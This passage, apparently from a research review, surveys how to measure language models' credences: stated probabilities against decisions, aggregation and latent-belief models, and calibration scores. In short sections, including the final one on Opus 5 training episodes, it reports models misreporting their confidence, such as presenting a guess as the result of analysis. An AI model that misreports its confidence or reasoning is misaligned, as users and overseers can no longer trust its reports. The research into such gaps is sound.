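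A model's stated probabilities and its choices can also improve separately. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to state accurate probabilities of severe hail, then asked for its probabilities and its warning decisions in separate conversations. Belief loss fell by 0.125, but total regret fell by only 0.024. Training the model on decisions instead reduced total regret by 0.184 and belief loss by only 0.020. At least in this small model, training on stated probabilities mostly didn't change the estimates the model acted on.

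### What a mismatch shows

A model's choices may not fit its stated confidence for several reasons. The model may report a number other than the credence it acts on, or its credence may change between the prompt that asks for its confidence and the prompt that offers the choice. It may also have preferences that the stated payoffs leave out, or fail to work out which choice is best given its credence. Pal and colleagues consider it plausible both that the methods of measuring confidence are flawed and that models have no fixed confidence to measure.

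Failure to apply the rule is the easiest problem to isolate, because a researcher can give the model a probability and ask only for the decision. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own earlier estimates without the evidence, its decisions agreed with them 100% of the time with medium reasoning and 87.7% without reasoning. When it estimated and decided in separate conversations, the two agreed 98.4% and 87.0% of the time. With reasoning, the few mismatches probably came from acting on a different estimate from the one it had reported. Without reasoning, the model seems to have had trouble applying the costs, although it may also not have accepted the probability it was given.

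*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model earned in games with the payoff it would have earned by making the best response to its own belief. The model earned less than this whether the researchers took its belief from what it wrote or decoded it from its internal activity. The result for written beliefs is more telling, because a network may never use the information that researchers can decode from it.

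Varying the stakes helps to identify an agent's preferences. An agent that gives losses double weight still becomes more careful as the penalty rises. Suppose a model answers a question with a confidence of 0.67 when a right answer earns 1 point and a mistake costs 100. Its expected loss is about 32 points, so a preference for answering could explain the choice only if answering were itself worth more than 32 points to the model. Disregard for the penalty more likely explains what Wang, Zhou and colleagues found.

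*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead estimates a model's preferences from its choices and stated beliefs together. According to Sun and colleagues, it found that models tend to return to their own preferences rather than adopt the user's. As with the programming contracts, an error in the stated belief can be mistaken for a preference here.

A false report is harder to distinguish from an unstable belief, because both can make a model fail the information test. Averaging many reports on each case would help. If the reports only fluctuate, the extra information in the action should shrink as the average settles, but it would remain if the reports systematically omit something. Asking for the report and the choice in one conversation also reduces instability, but the model can then choose whatever fits the number it has just written.

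The most informative design would combine these controls. Suppose a model treats gains and losses equally in bets on a fair coin and decides correctly when given a probability, but repeatedly writes "95%" for the Danube claim in some conversations and repeatedly stops accepting bets on it at a threshold of 0.7 in others. The leading explanation for the mismatch would then be that the reported 95% is false. This design would not detect a model that also placed its bets to match its false report.

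## Combining many outputs into one latent belief

Asking a language model about one claim in several ways usually produces different numbers. The simplest way to combine them is to average them, as people do with experts' forecasts. The alternative is to fit a statistical model in which a single hidden number, the latent belief, accounts for all the outputs, and then check whether this number predicts further outputs.

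### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.60 in the Danube claim in one reply and 0.99 in another. The mean of the two is about 0.80. Their odds are 1.5 to 1 and 99 to 1, and averaging the log-odds gives about 12 to 1, or 0.92. This result is higher because 0.99 lies much further from 0.5 on the log-odds scale.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a reason to prefer averaging log-odds. Updating by Bayes' rule means adding the strength of the evidence to the log-odds. If several judges start from the same probability and each receives some evidence, the mean of their log-odds is what a judge with the same starting probability would have after receiving evidence of average strength.

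Averaging log-odds has the drawback of being sensitive to extreme reports. For reports of 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.99, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean (which here drops the lowest and the highest) are all about 0.80, while the mean of the log-odds gives 0.86. If the last report were 1, its log-odds would be infinite, and the researcher would have to replace it with a value below 1. Using 0.99 gives 0.86 again, but using 0.9999 gives 0.94.

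The choice among the simpler rules may matter less than having several reports to combine. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which language models search for evidence and then forecast events. On one set of questions, the average squared error was 0.1182 for a single forecast. With ten forecasts per question, it was 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median.

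### Extremising

Forecasters often push an average further from 0.5 by multiplying the log-odds by a factor *d* above 1, which they call extremising. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so if *p<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th of *n* reports, the combined estimate *p̂* satisfies

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{d/n}$$

With *d* = √3 (about 1.73), a combined estimate of 0.80 becomes 0.92. This factor reduced the error of *AIA Forecaster* from 0.1140 to 0.1085, but the method makes a forecast worse if the combined estimate is on the wrong side of 0.5.

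*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the benefit of extremising to two causes. One is that random errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the mean towards the middle. Suppose a credence is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and noise multiplies the odds by four in one report and divides them by four in another. The reports are then 0.99 and 0.83, and their mean is 0.91. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers 0.95 without extremising.

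The other cause is that judges may have seen different evidence. Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two judges each see one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will land heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined probability is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 3/4, which corresponds to *d* = 1.58.

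The right factor therefore depends on how much the judges' evidence overlaps. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, conclude that the average forecast of close collaborators needs little extremising and that forecasts from very different sources need a lot. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor with a good worst-case guarantee when the overlap is unknown. Their factor approaches √3 as the number of judges grows. It applies to the average's distance from the judges' shared starting probability, which need not be 0.5. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients and every judge gives a particular patient 0.30. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers the estimate to 0.19, whereas moving √3 times as far from 0.10 in log-odds raises it to 0.54.

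Repeated queries with the same prompt resemble judges who saw the same flip, because the model's weights and the text are identical each time. (Runs that search the web separately may find different evidence.) Extremising can still make the model's forecasts more accurate if the model tends to hedge. But if the model has a credence of 0.80 and reports it accurately ten times, extremising gives 0.92, which overstates the credence.

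### Errors that repeated queries share

More reports make an average more accurate if their errors are independent and unbiased. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how far this applies to one model's answers. They asked 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to estimate 529 quantities, collected 2.51 million answers, and split each answer's error, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

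error = overall bias of the model + error specific to the question + error of the single answer

Averaging reduces only the third part. Adding the same amount to every answer moves the mean, the median and the trimmed mean by that amount, so the first two parts pass through unchanged. For the median model, the question-specific part made up 91% of the variance. If *ρ* is this share, *N* answers have the same expected squared error, leaving the overall bias aside, as

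$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1. Using 30 answers instead of one reduced the average error by a median of 1.7%. If the models had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 changed the error of a group of answers by about 1% at most.

These errors are distances from the truth, so they include both the model's mistaken beliefs and distortions from the prompt. A measure of credence should remove only the distortions, but thirty answers to one prompt can't separate the two.

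Forecasters can avoid some shared errors by using different models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 ways of taking five forecasts from a pool of five models on 113 questions about world events. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts were less correlated with the others. But other models' forecasts don't help measure a single model's credence, so a researcher measuring it has to vary the prompt instead.

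Averaging answers over several wordings reduces an error only if the error changes with the wording. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven current models for probabilities in three wordings and compared each direct answer with the answer implied by the model's other probabilities. The mismatch was equally large on average for GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of GLM's mismatch changed with the wording, so averaging would reduce it, but much of Gemini's persisted across all three wordings.

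### The nearest coherent set

The implied answers in Potash's test come from logically related claims. Reports about such claims can be used to correct one another, because the rules of probability allow only some combinations. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) replaces a set of reports with the nearest set that obeys those rules.

Suppose a model gives 0.80 to "the Danube is longer", 0.25 to "the Dnieper is longer" and 0.10 to "they are equally long". These sum to 1.15 rather than 1. If squared differences measure distance, the nearest coherent set is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, which lowers each number by 0.05. Hess and Levine also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra surprise expected from using the wrong probabilities. Minimizing it lowers all three log-odds by the same amount and gives about 0.74, 0.19 and 0.07.

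When every report concerns the same claim, minimizing squared differences gives the mean, and minimizing the divergence gives the mean of the log-odds. Both averages are therefore special cases of this method, and choosing between them means choosing a measure of distance.

Predd and colleagues proved that, if the distance matches a proper scoring rule, the repaired set always scores better than the original. In the example, the total squared error falls from 0.1125 to 0.105 if the Danube is longer, and by the same 0.0075 if either other claim is true. The guarantee is modest because the repair removes only the error caused by inconsistency among the probabilities. It would not change probabilities of 0.20 for the Danube and 0.80 for the Dnieper, even though the Danube is longer.

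The method returns a coherent set whatever numbers go in, so the coherence of the result is no evidence that the model had a belief, and the size of the repair is more informative. Hess and Levine propose applying the method to estimates decoded from a model's internal activity. They suggest that a large repair might mean either that the model has no beliefs about the claims or that the decoding failed to find them. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) built the rules of probability into the decoding. It recovered coherent probabilities from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, and found that models with more coherent judgments yielded better probabilities.

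### One hidden number for each case

An accepted bet or a grade such as "somewhat likely" has no obvious place in an average of probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's model, published in September 2026, can use such outputs because it estimates a separate link between each kind of output and the belief. It assigns a hidden number *z*, from 0 to 1, to each case, such as one patient who may have a disease, and makes four assumptions:

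- Across cases, *z* follows a prior distribution, which describes how common each value is before the researcher sees any outputs. The fit determines its shape through seven adjustable points.
- The stated probability follows a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with mean *z*. A precision *φ* controls how closely the reports cluster around *z*. For *z* = 0.80, their standard deviation is 0.12 when *φ* is 10 and 0.04 when it is 100.
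- The log-odds of saying yes to decision *j* are a straight line in the log-odds of *z*. Answers on a scale of several grades follow a similar rule with a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring grades.
- Once *z* is fixed, the outputs are independent, so *z* has to account for everything that they have in common.

In symbols, the stated probability and the decisions follow

$$a_{\text{prob}}\sim\text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

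$$\log\frac{P(a_j=\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(a_j=\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

The offset *α<sub>j</sub>* and slope *β<sub>j</sub>* are the shift and stretch that each prompt introduces. With a steep slope, the model switches abruptly from no to yes, while a shallow slope means its decisions are noisy. The decision threshold is the *z* whose log-odds equal −*α<sub>j</sub>*/*β<sub>j</sub>*. The slope must be positive so that a higher *z* always makes yes more likely.

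This restriction gives *z* much of its meaning. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if the links were flexible enough. For example, successive decimal places of *z* could store the answers to successive prompts, but a straight line with a positive slope couldn't recover those answers.

Nobody observes *z*, so the likelihood of a case's outputs averages over all its possible values:

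$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_J)=\int_0^1 P(z)\prod_{j=1}^{J}P(a_j\mid z)\,dz$$

Smolin and Wilder choose the prior, the precision, the offsets, the slopes and the cut-offs that make the outputs in a training set most probable. They then keep these values fixed. For a new case, they use Bayes' rule to infer *z* from some of the outputs, and predict the others from the result. The prediction can fail because the withheld outputs are not used to estimate *z* for that case.

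### A small worked case

Suppose *z* can only be 0.60, 0.80 or 0.95, with equal prior weight on each. The model states a probability of 0.90 for the Danube claim, with a precision of 10, and then declines a bet that is worth taking only at a credence above 0.90. If the slope for this bet is 1 and the model's threshold is exactly 0.90, with no further offset, the odds that the model accepts are the odds of *z* divided by 9.

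| Possible *z* | Density of a stated 0.90 | Weight after the report | Chance of declining the bet | Weight after declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 3.44 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 2.22 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Because the prior weights are equal, dividing each density by their total, 5.96, gives the weights after the report. The average of *z* under these weights, called the posterior mean, is about 0.85. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding chance of declining and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the weights in the last column. The mean of *z* under those weights is about 0.82.

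The report of 0.90 is stronger evidence for *z* = 0.80 than for *z* = 0.95, even though 0.90 is closer to 0.95. At this low precision, a model with *z* = 0.95 would mostly report numbers very close to 1, so it would be less likely to report 0.90.

The refusal has only a small effect because a slope of 1 means the decisions are very noisy. With a slope of 5 and the same threshold, a model with *z* = 0.95 would decline only 2% of the time, and the refusal would lower the mean to 0.79. Unlike an average, the fit therefore gives more weight to outputs that follow *z* closely.

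The weights also predict that a further bet with a threshold of 0.80 and a slope of 1 has a 61% chance of acceptance after the report alone and 55% after both the report and the refusal. Hundreds of such predictions can test the whole model, though a single bet can't confirm or refute either figure.

This calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If the researcher counted the same report of 0.90 twice, the weight on 0.60 would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 without any new information. The five estimates that Jhang requested in a single reply would cause the same problem. Smolin and Wilder reduce this risk by giving each prompt separately.

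### Predicting one output from the others

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the models read the profile of a participant in an American health survey and judged whether the participant had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, they read the transcript of an unfinished game and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third domain, they read about two versions of a social science survey and judged which would produce the higher average response.

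Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. For three, it gave the likelihood of the event as a number, one of five ranges, or a grade from "very unlikely" to "very likely". For the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these prompts gave no rule for deciding. The other 12 presented four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) in three ways: stated directly, as the costs of the two kinds of error, and as a bet.

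The researchers fitted each model and domain separately and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability reports, then the reports from the decisions. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Plots of these models' decisions against *z* sloped gently upwards, while those of strong models came closer to a step at a threshold.

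A harder test asked whether the links between *z* and the decisions transfer to unfamiliar prompts. For this, Smolin and Wilder gave all the framings one offset and one slope, and put the threshold *τ<sub>j</sub>* stated or implied by the prompt into the formula:

$$\log\frac{P(a_j=\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(a_j=\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\left(\log\frac{z}{1-z}-\log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right)$$

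The researchers fitted it on two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and finally withheld a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Inferring *z* from the probability reports instead of other decisions gave similar results, except that predictions for Werewolf from the other two domains accounted for less of the variance. Weaker models' decisions were much harder to predict in an unfamiliar setting.

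For the best models, the stated probability alone was almost as useful as the full set of outputs. A *z* inferred from it retained over 90% of the above-chance concordance of a *z* inferred from all the other outputs. If the other outputs gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would give at least 0.86. A researcher who only needs to rank cases by a strong model's belief can therefore ask for a probability and skip the other 15 prompts. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute.

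A model can rank cases correctly and still apply the wrong threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra's fitted thresholds were closest to those in the prompts. Weaker models deviated more, and their thresholds differed between framings that should have been equivalent. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the same risk in another framing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief but not hold them directly as probabilities. They leave open whether the reluctance to bet is irrational, since risk aversion could also explain it.

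They also checked whether one hidden number per case was enough. They tried giving each case two, and separately tried replacing the straight lines with flexible rising curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions in the 27 combinations of model and domain.

Finally, they applied a version of the information test from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, with *z* in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information about the truth beyond *z*, and the average violation was below 5% on the researchers' scale. This test is easier to pass than the original because they estimated *z* from all 16 outputs, including the decision being tested.

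### What fixes the scale of *z*

Researchers have to set the numerical scale of a hidden variable by convention, because no number of decisions can determine it. Doubling the log-odds of every *z* and halving every slope leaves the probability of each decision unchanged. According to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), social scientists usually set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 and choose which direction counts as up.

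Smolin and Wilder instead assume that the stated probability equals *z* on average. If a model with a credence of 0.80 consistently writes 0.94, the fit will place *z* near 0.94. This won't make the predictions worse, because the slopes and offsets will compensate.

The thresholds provide a partial check. Suppose a model doubles the log-odds of its credence when it states a probability, but uses its actual credence when it decides. If it follows an instruction to act when its credence is above 20%, its fitted threshold will be about 6%, because it would report a credence of 20% as about 6%. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which is evidence against a large distortion of this kind. But the instructed thresholds were all between 5% and 33.3%, so the comparison provides little evidence about distortions at high probabilities.

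A model's outputs cannot reveal a distortion that affects its stated probability and its decisions equally. If a model always reported 0.94 and bet accordingly, its outputs could not show whether its credence was really 0.80. A behaviourist would conclude that the credence is simply 0.94, while a mentalist would want evidence from outside the 16 prompts.

### Whether *z* is a belief about the event

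A single number can fit many answers well without measuring what the researcher intended. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one component accounted for 47% of the variance in language models' scores on 45 psychological questionnaires, and partly reflected a common way of responding.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) separated such habits from personality traits by using statements with opposite meanings. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool". Across about 21,000 people, average agreement with the two kinds of statement had a correlation of −0.82. Across 56 language models, the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. A tendency to favour one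 end of the scale explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models, but only 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

Smolin and Wilder's method is less vulnerable to this problem because they fit each model separately. A model that answers yes too readily in every case gets a higher offset for each decision, which leaves *z* unchanged. The method is still vulnerable if this tendency varies from case to case. For example, a long and alarming patient profile might make a model more likely to state a high number, recommend screening and accept a bet, regardless of its credence that the patient is ill.

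None of the 16 prompts asks for the probability that the event is false or offers a bet against it. A belief that the patient is ill and a general tendency to say yes would therefore push the answers in the same direction, and *z* could reflect both. The two-number check cannot separate them if they affect all the prompts in the same proportion, because a second number would not improve the fit.

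Asking about the negation too would separate the model's credence from its habit of favoring whatever the prompt asks about. Suppose a model states a probability of 0.86 for the Danube claim (odds of 6 to 1) and 0.27 for its negation (odds of 3 to 8). If the credence enters the two log-odds with opposite signs and the habit enters both with the same sign, half their difference gives odds of 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.80. Half their sum gives the effect of the habit, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 in both cases. A version of Smolin and Wilder's experiment with half of its prompts reversed could estimate both quantities for every case.

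*z* may also describe the case more than the model. Age, hypertension and diabetes all raise the risk of kidney disease, so a count of risk factors might predict much of what any competent model writes about a patient. Some dependence on risk factors is appropriate, because a reasonable credence follows the evidence. But good predictions across patients don't by themselves show that the model forms a belief that then guides its separate answers.

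The transfer between domains is a partial answer. The same formula links the reports to the decisions in both settings, even though risk factors for kidney disease are useless for finding werewolves. But strength of evidence could play the same part in each domain. Smolin and Wilder provide stronger support by holding the case fixed. They found that one output generally predicted another better when both followed the same train of thought, and the facts of the case can't explain that difference. Comparing *z* with a predictor that sees only those facts would also help.

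Smolin and Wilder argue only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

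## Calibration: comparing the estimates with outcomes

A latent belief can predict a model's other answers even if it is wrong about the world. Calibration tests compare the estimates with whether the claims were actually true. An estimate of 0.8 is compatible with a single claim being either true or false, so researchers collect many claims and check how often they were true at each level of the estimate.

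### Two forecasters and 100 claims

Suppose 70 of 100 claims about rivers are true. Forecaster A gives every claim a probability of 0.70. Forecaster B gives 0.90 to 60 claims, of which 57 are true, and 0.50 to the other 40, of which 13 are true.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the *N* estimates into bins of similar values. If bin *b* contains *n<sub>b</sub>* claims with a mean estimate of *p̄<sub>b</sub>*, and a share *ȳ<sub>b</sub>* of them are true, then

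$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

A's error is 0. B is 0.05 too low on 60 claims and 0.175 too high on 40, so B's error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.10. A therefore has the lower error, even though it doesn't separate true claims from false ones at all. Matta and colleagues object to relying on calibration alone for the same reason, since a model that always stated its overall accuracy would score perfectly.

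The Brier score, the squared error from the discussion of training, gives a different verdict when averaged over all the claims. It is 0.21 for A and 0.13 for B, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this average splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the estimates and the outcomes in each bin, $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2$. Despite the name, a high value is bad.
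- Resolution is $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2$, where *ȳ* is the share of all claims that are true. It is high when the bins separate mostly true claims from mostly false ones.
- Uncertainty is *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*), which depends only on the claims. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The split is exact when all the estimates in a bin are equal, and otherwise leaves a small remainder.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also measures discrimination, and it needs no bins. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Pairing each of the 70 true claims with each of the 30 false ones gives 2,100 pairs. B ranks 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them correctly and ties on 522, so its AUROC is (1,539 + 261)/2,100, or 0.86. A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

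| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.014 | 0.094 | 0.86 |

B is less calibrated and more informative. Someone deciding which claims to check would learn nothing from A.

### Questions, bins and sample size

Calibration depends on the questions as well as the estimates, so A's perfect score is specific to this mix of questions. If half of A's claims concerned long rivers and 90% of those were true, while only 50% of the rest were, A's estimates would be 0.20 too low for the river claims and 0.20 too high for the others.

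Real models show the same dependence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports average stated confidence minus accuracy for each of 12 models on standard and hard tasks. The difference was higher on the hard tasks, rising from 0.11 to 0.37 for the GPT model, from 0.10 to 0.34 for Gemini, and from −0.03 to 0.20 for Claude, which went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues varied the difficulty while keeping the type of question fixed (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). They told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. American life tables supplied the correct probability for each guess. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the correct figure was 9.6%. With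 a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that is 80% confident about everything is overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Michael and colleagues found the effect to be much weaker in the five reasoning models they tested than in the six chat models.

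The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If a researcher put all of B's estimates into one bin, their mean would be 0.74 and the share of true claims 0.70, a gap of only 0.04, because B's errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. Merging bins cannot raise the calibration error. But narrow bins contain few claims, so chance gaps between the mean estimate and the share of true claims inflate the error, which uses absolute values and so doesn't let gaps in different bins cancel. With ten claims in a bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives them all 0.70 will show an average gap of 0.11. With 1,000 claims, the average gap falls to about 0.01.

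### Stated confidence and answer agreement on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues, whose format experiment found little agreement between three ways of asking for confidence, also compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. They measured stated confidence by converting five verbal grades to numbers. The comparison used 842 questions with both measures, and the small Qwen2.5 models had answered 28% of them correctly.

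| Readout | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Answer agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has about half the calibration error of answer agreement, but also about half the resolution. Like Forecaster A's estimates, most of its values lie close to the overall accuracy. Answer agreement is 0.006 worse on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution, so it has the better Brier score. Calibration error also depends on the number of bins. A third readout, decoded from the models' internal activity, had an error of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10.

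However, Ghosh and colleagues first recalibrated the models' original confidences, separately for each combination of model and question set. This moves an uninformative readout towards the average accuracy for that combination, which improves its calibration. Recalibration can also raise the readout's resolution when the results are pooled, because the readout then separates easy question sets from hard ones. Some of the resolution in the table may therefore come from the recalibration.

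Matta and colleagues scored unadjusted estimates from a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 factual questions. Unlike the other study, they found that answer frequency was better calibrated than stated confidence, with a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.251 versus 0.778. Both studies found that answer frequency discriminated better; in Matta and colleagues' results, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. Recalibration can correct a readout's numerical level, so discrimination is usually a better reason to choose a readout than calibration.

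### Recalibration

To recalibrate a readout, a researcher uses claims whose truth is known to fit a function from the estimates to the probability of being true. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same positive number. For Forecaster B, dividing by 0.75 turns 0.90 into 0.95, which matches the share of those claims that were true. But it leaves 0.50 unchanged, because the log-odds of 0.50 are zero, even though only 32.5% of the claims with that estimate were true.

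Isotonic regression is more flexible. Of all the step functions that never fall as the estimate rises, it picks the one with the smallest squared error. If 50% of the claims given 0.6 were true and only 40% of those given 0.7, it would give both groups the same value. For B, it replaces 0.90 with 0.95 and 0.50 with 0.325. The calibration error falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.116, while the resolution and the AUROC stay the same. These results overstate how well the method works because they come from the claims used to fit it. With few claims, isotonic regression fits chance variation, so researchers need to test it on separate claims. Neither method would help A, who gives every claim the same number.

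Like Dixon's correction of token probabilities, recalibration uses the correct answers, so it can remove errors that are part of the model's credence rather than errors in measuring it. Suppose B's credence in each of those 40 claims really is 0.50. B would pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if a particular claim is true, but someone whose credence was the recalibrated 0.325 would refuse. Because recalibration makes the estimate better at predicting whether a claim is true but worse at predicting what B will do, a researcher measuring credence should keep the original estimate and report its calibration separately.

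### How well calibrated models were in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations and questions that nobody could answer without having seen a particular place or object. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

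Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had similar Brier scores, but much of Gemini's good score came from answering more questions correctly, whereas the volunteer was better at judging which answers to doubt. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 if it had always stated 82.7% confidence. Its actual confidence lowered that score by 0.040, where lower is better. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating that figure, but the volunteer's actual confidence lowered the score by 0.103.

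Results on other tasks vary widely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs. At its highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2 had an error of less than 0.01. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers to a question-answering test. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had a mean confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%.

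The gap was much wider in a study of research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model's average probability for the remaining 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean. The calibration error was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 every time.

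The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given an estimate of at least 0.75, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine problems solved, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, and some of the solutions shared a method.

Asking for 100 problems with a 50% chance of success probably contributed to the overconfidence. A model that couldn't find that many had to leave the list short or overstate its chances. Selecting problems for their high estimates also favours those the model has overestimated, even if its estimates for all open problems are right on average.

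Developers often measure something slightly different. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a factual test in which the model may abstain. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's credence in its answer exceeds 0.5. Compared with Opus 4.8, Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy but also a 6% higher rate of false answers. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, which is roughly the rate at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Such a test checks confidence near one threshold and provides little evidence about whether answers the model holds with 0.9 credence are right 90% of the time.

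### Calibration as evidence of belief

A sincere believer can be badly calibrated. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard–easy effect), but they still have beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra may likewise have had a credence of 0.6 that it would solve each problem and been wrong, as mathematicians often are about open problems.

Alternatively, an overconfident statement may misreport a more cautious belief. When Anthropic reviewed about one and a half million episodes from Opus 5's training, the clearest worrying pattern was final answers that were more confident than the reasoning could support. In one episode, the model guessed option B of a visual puzzle in its reasoning, but its answer presented B as the result of an analysis it had not done. In another, the reasoning repeatedly arrived at a probability of 0.85, but the model then wrote 0.82.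 That misreport would hardly affect a calibration score.

Good calibration can also come from something other than belief. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting probabilities that are merely useful. They cite Lin and colleagues' 2022 warning that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. The distinction may not matter to a developer who wants reliable warnings about errors, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model is honest.

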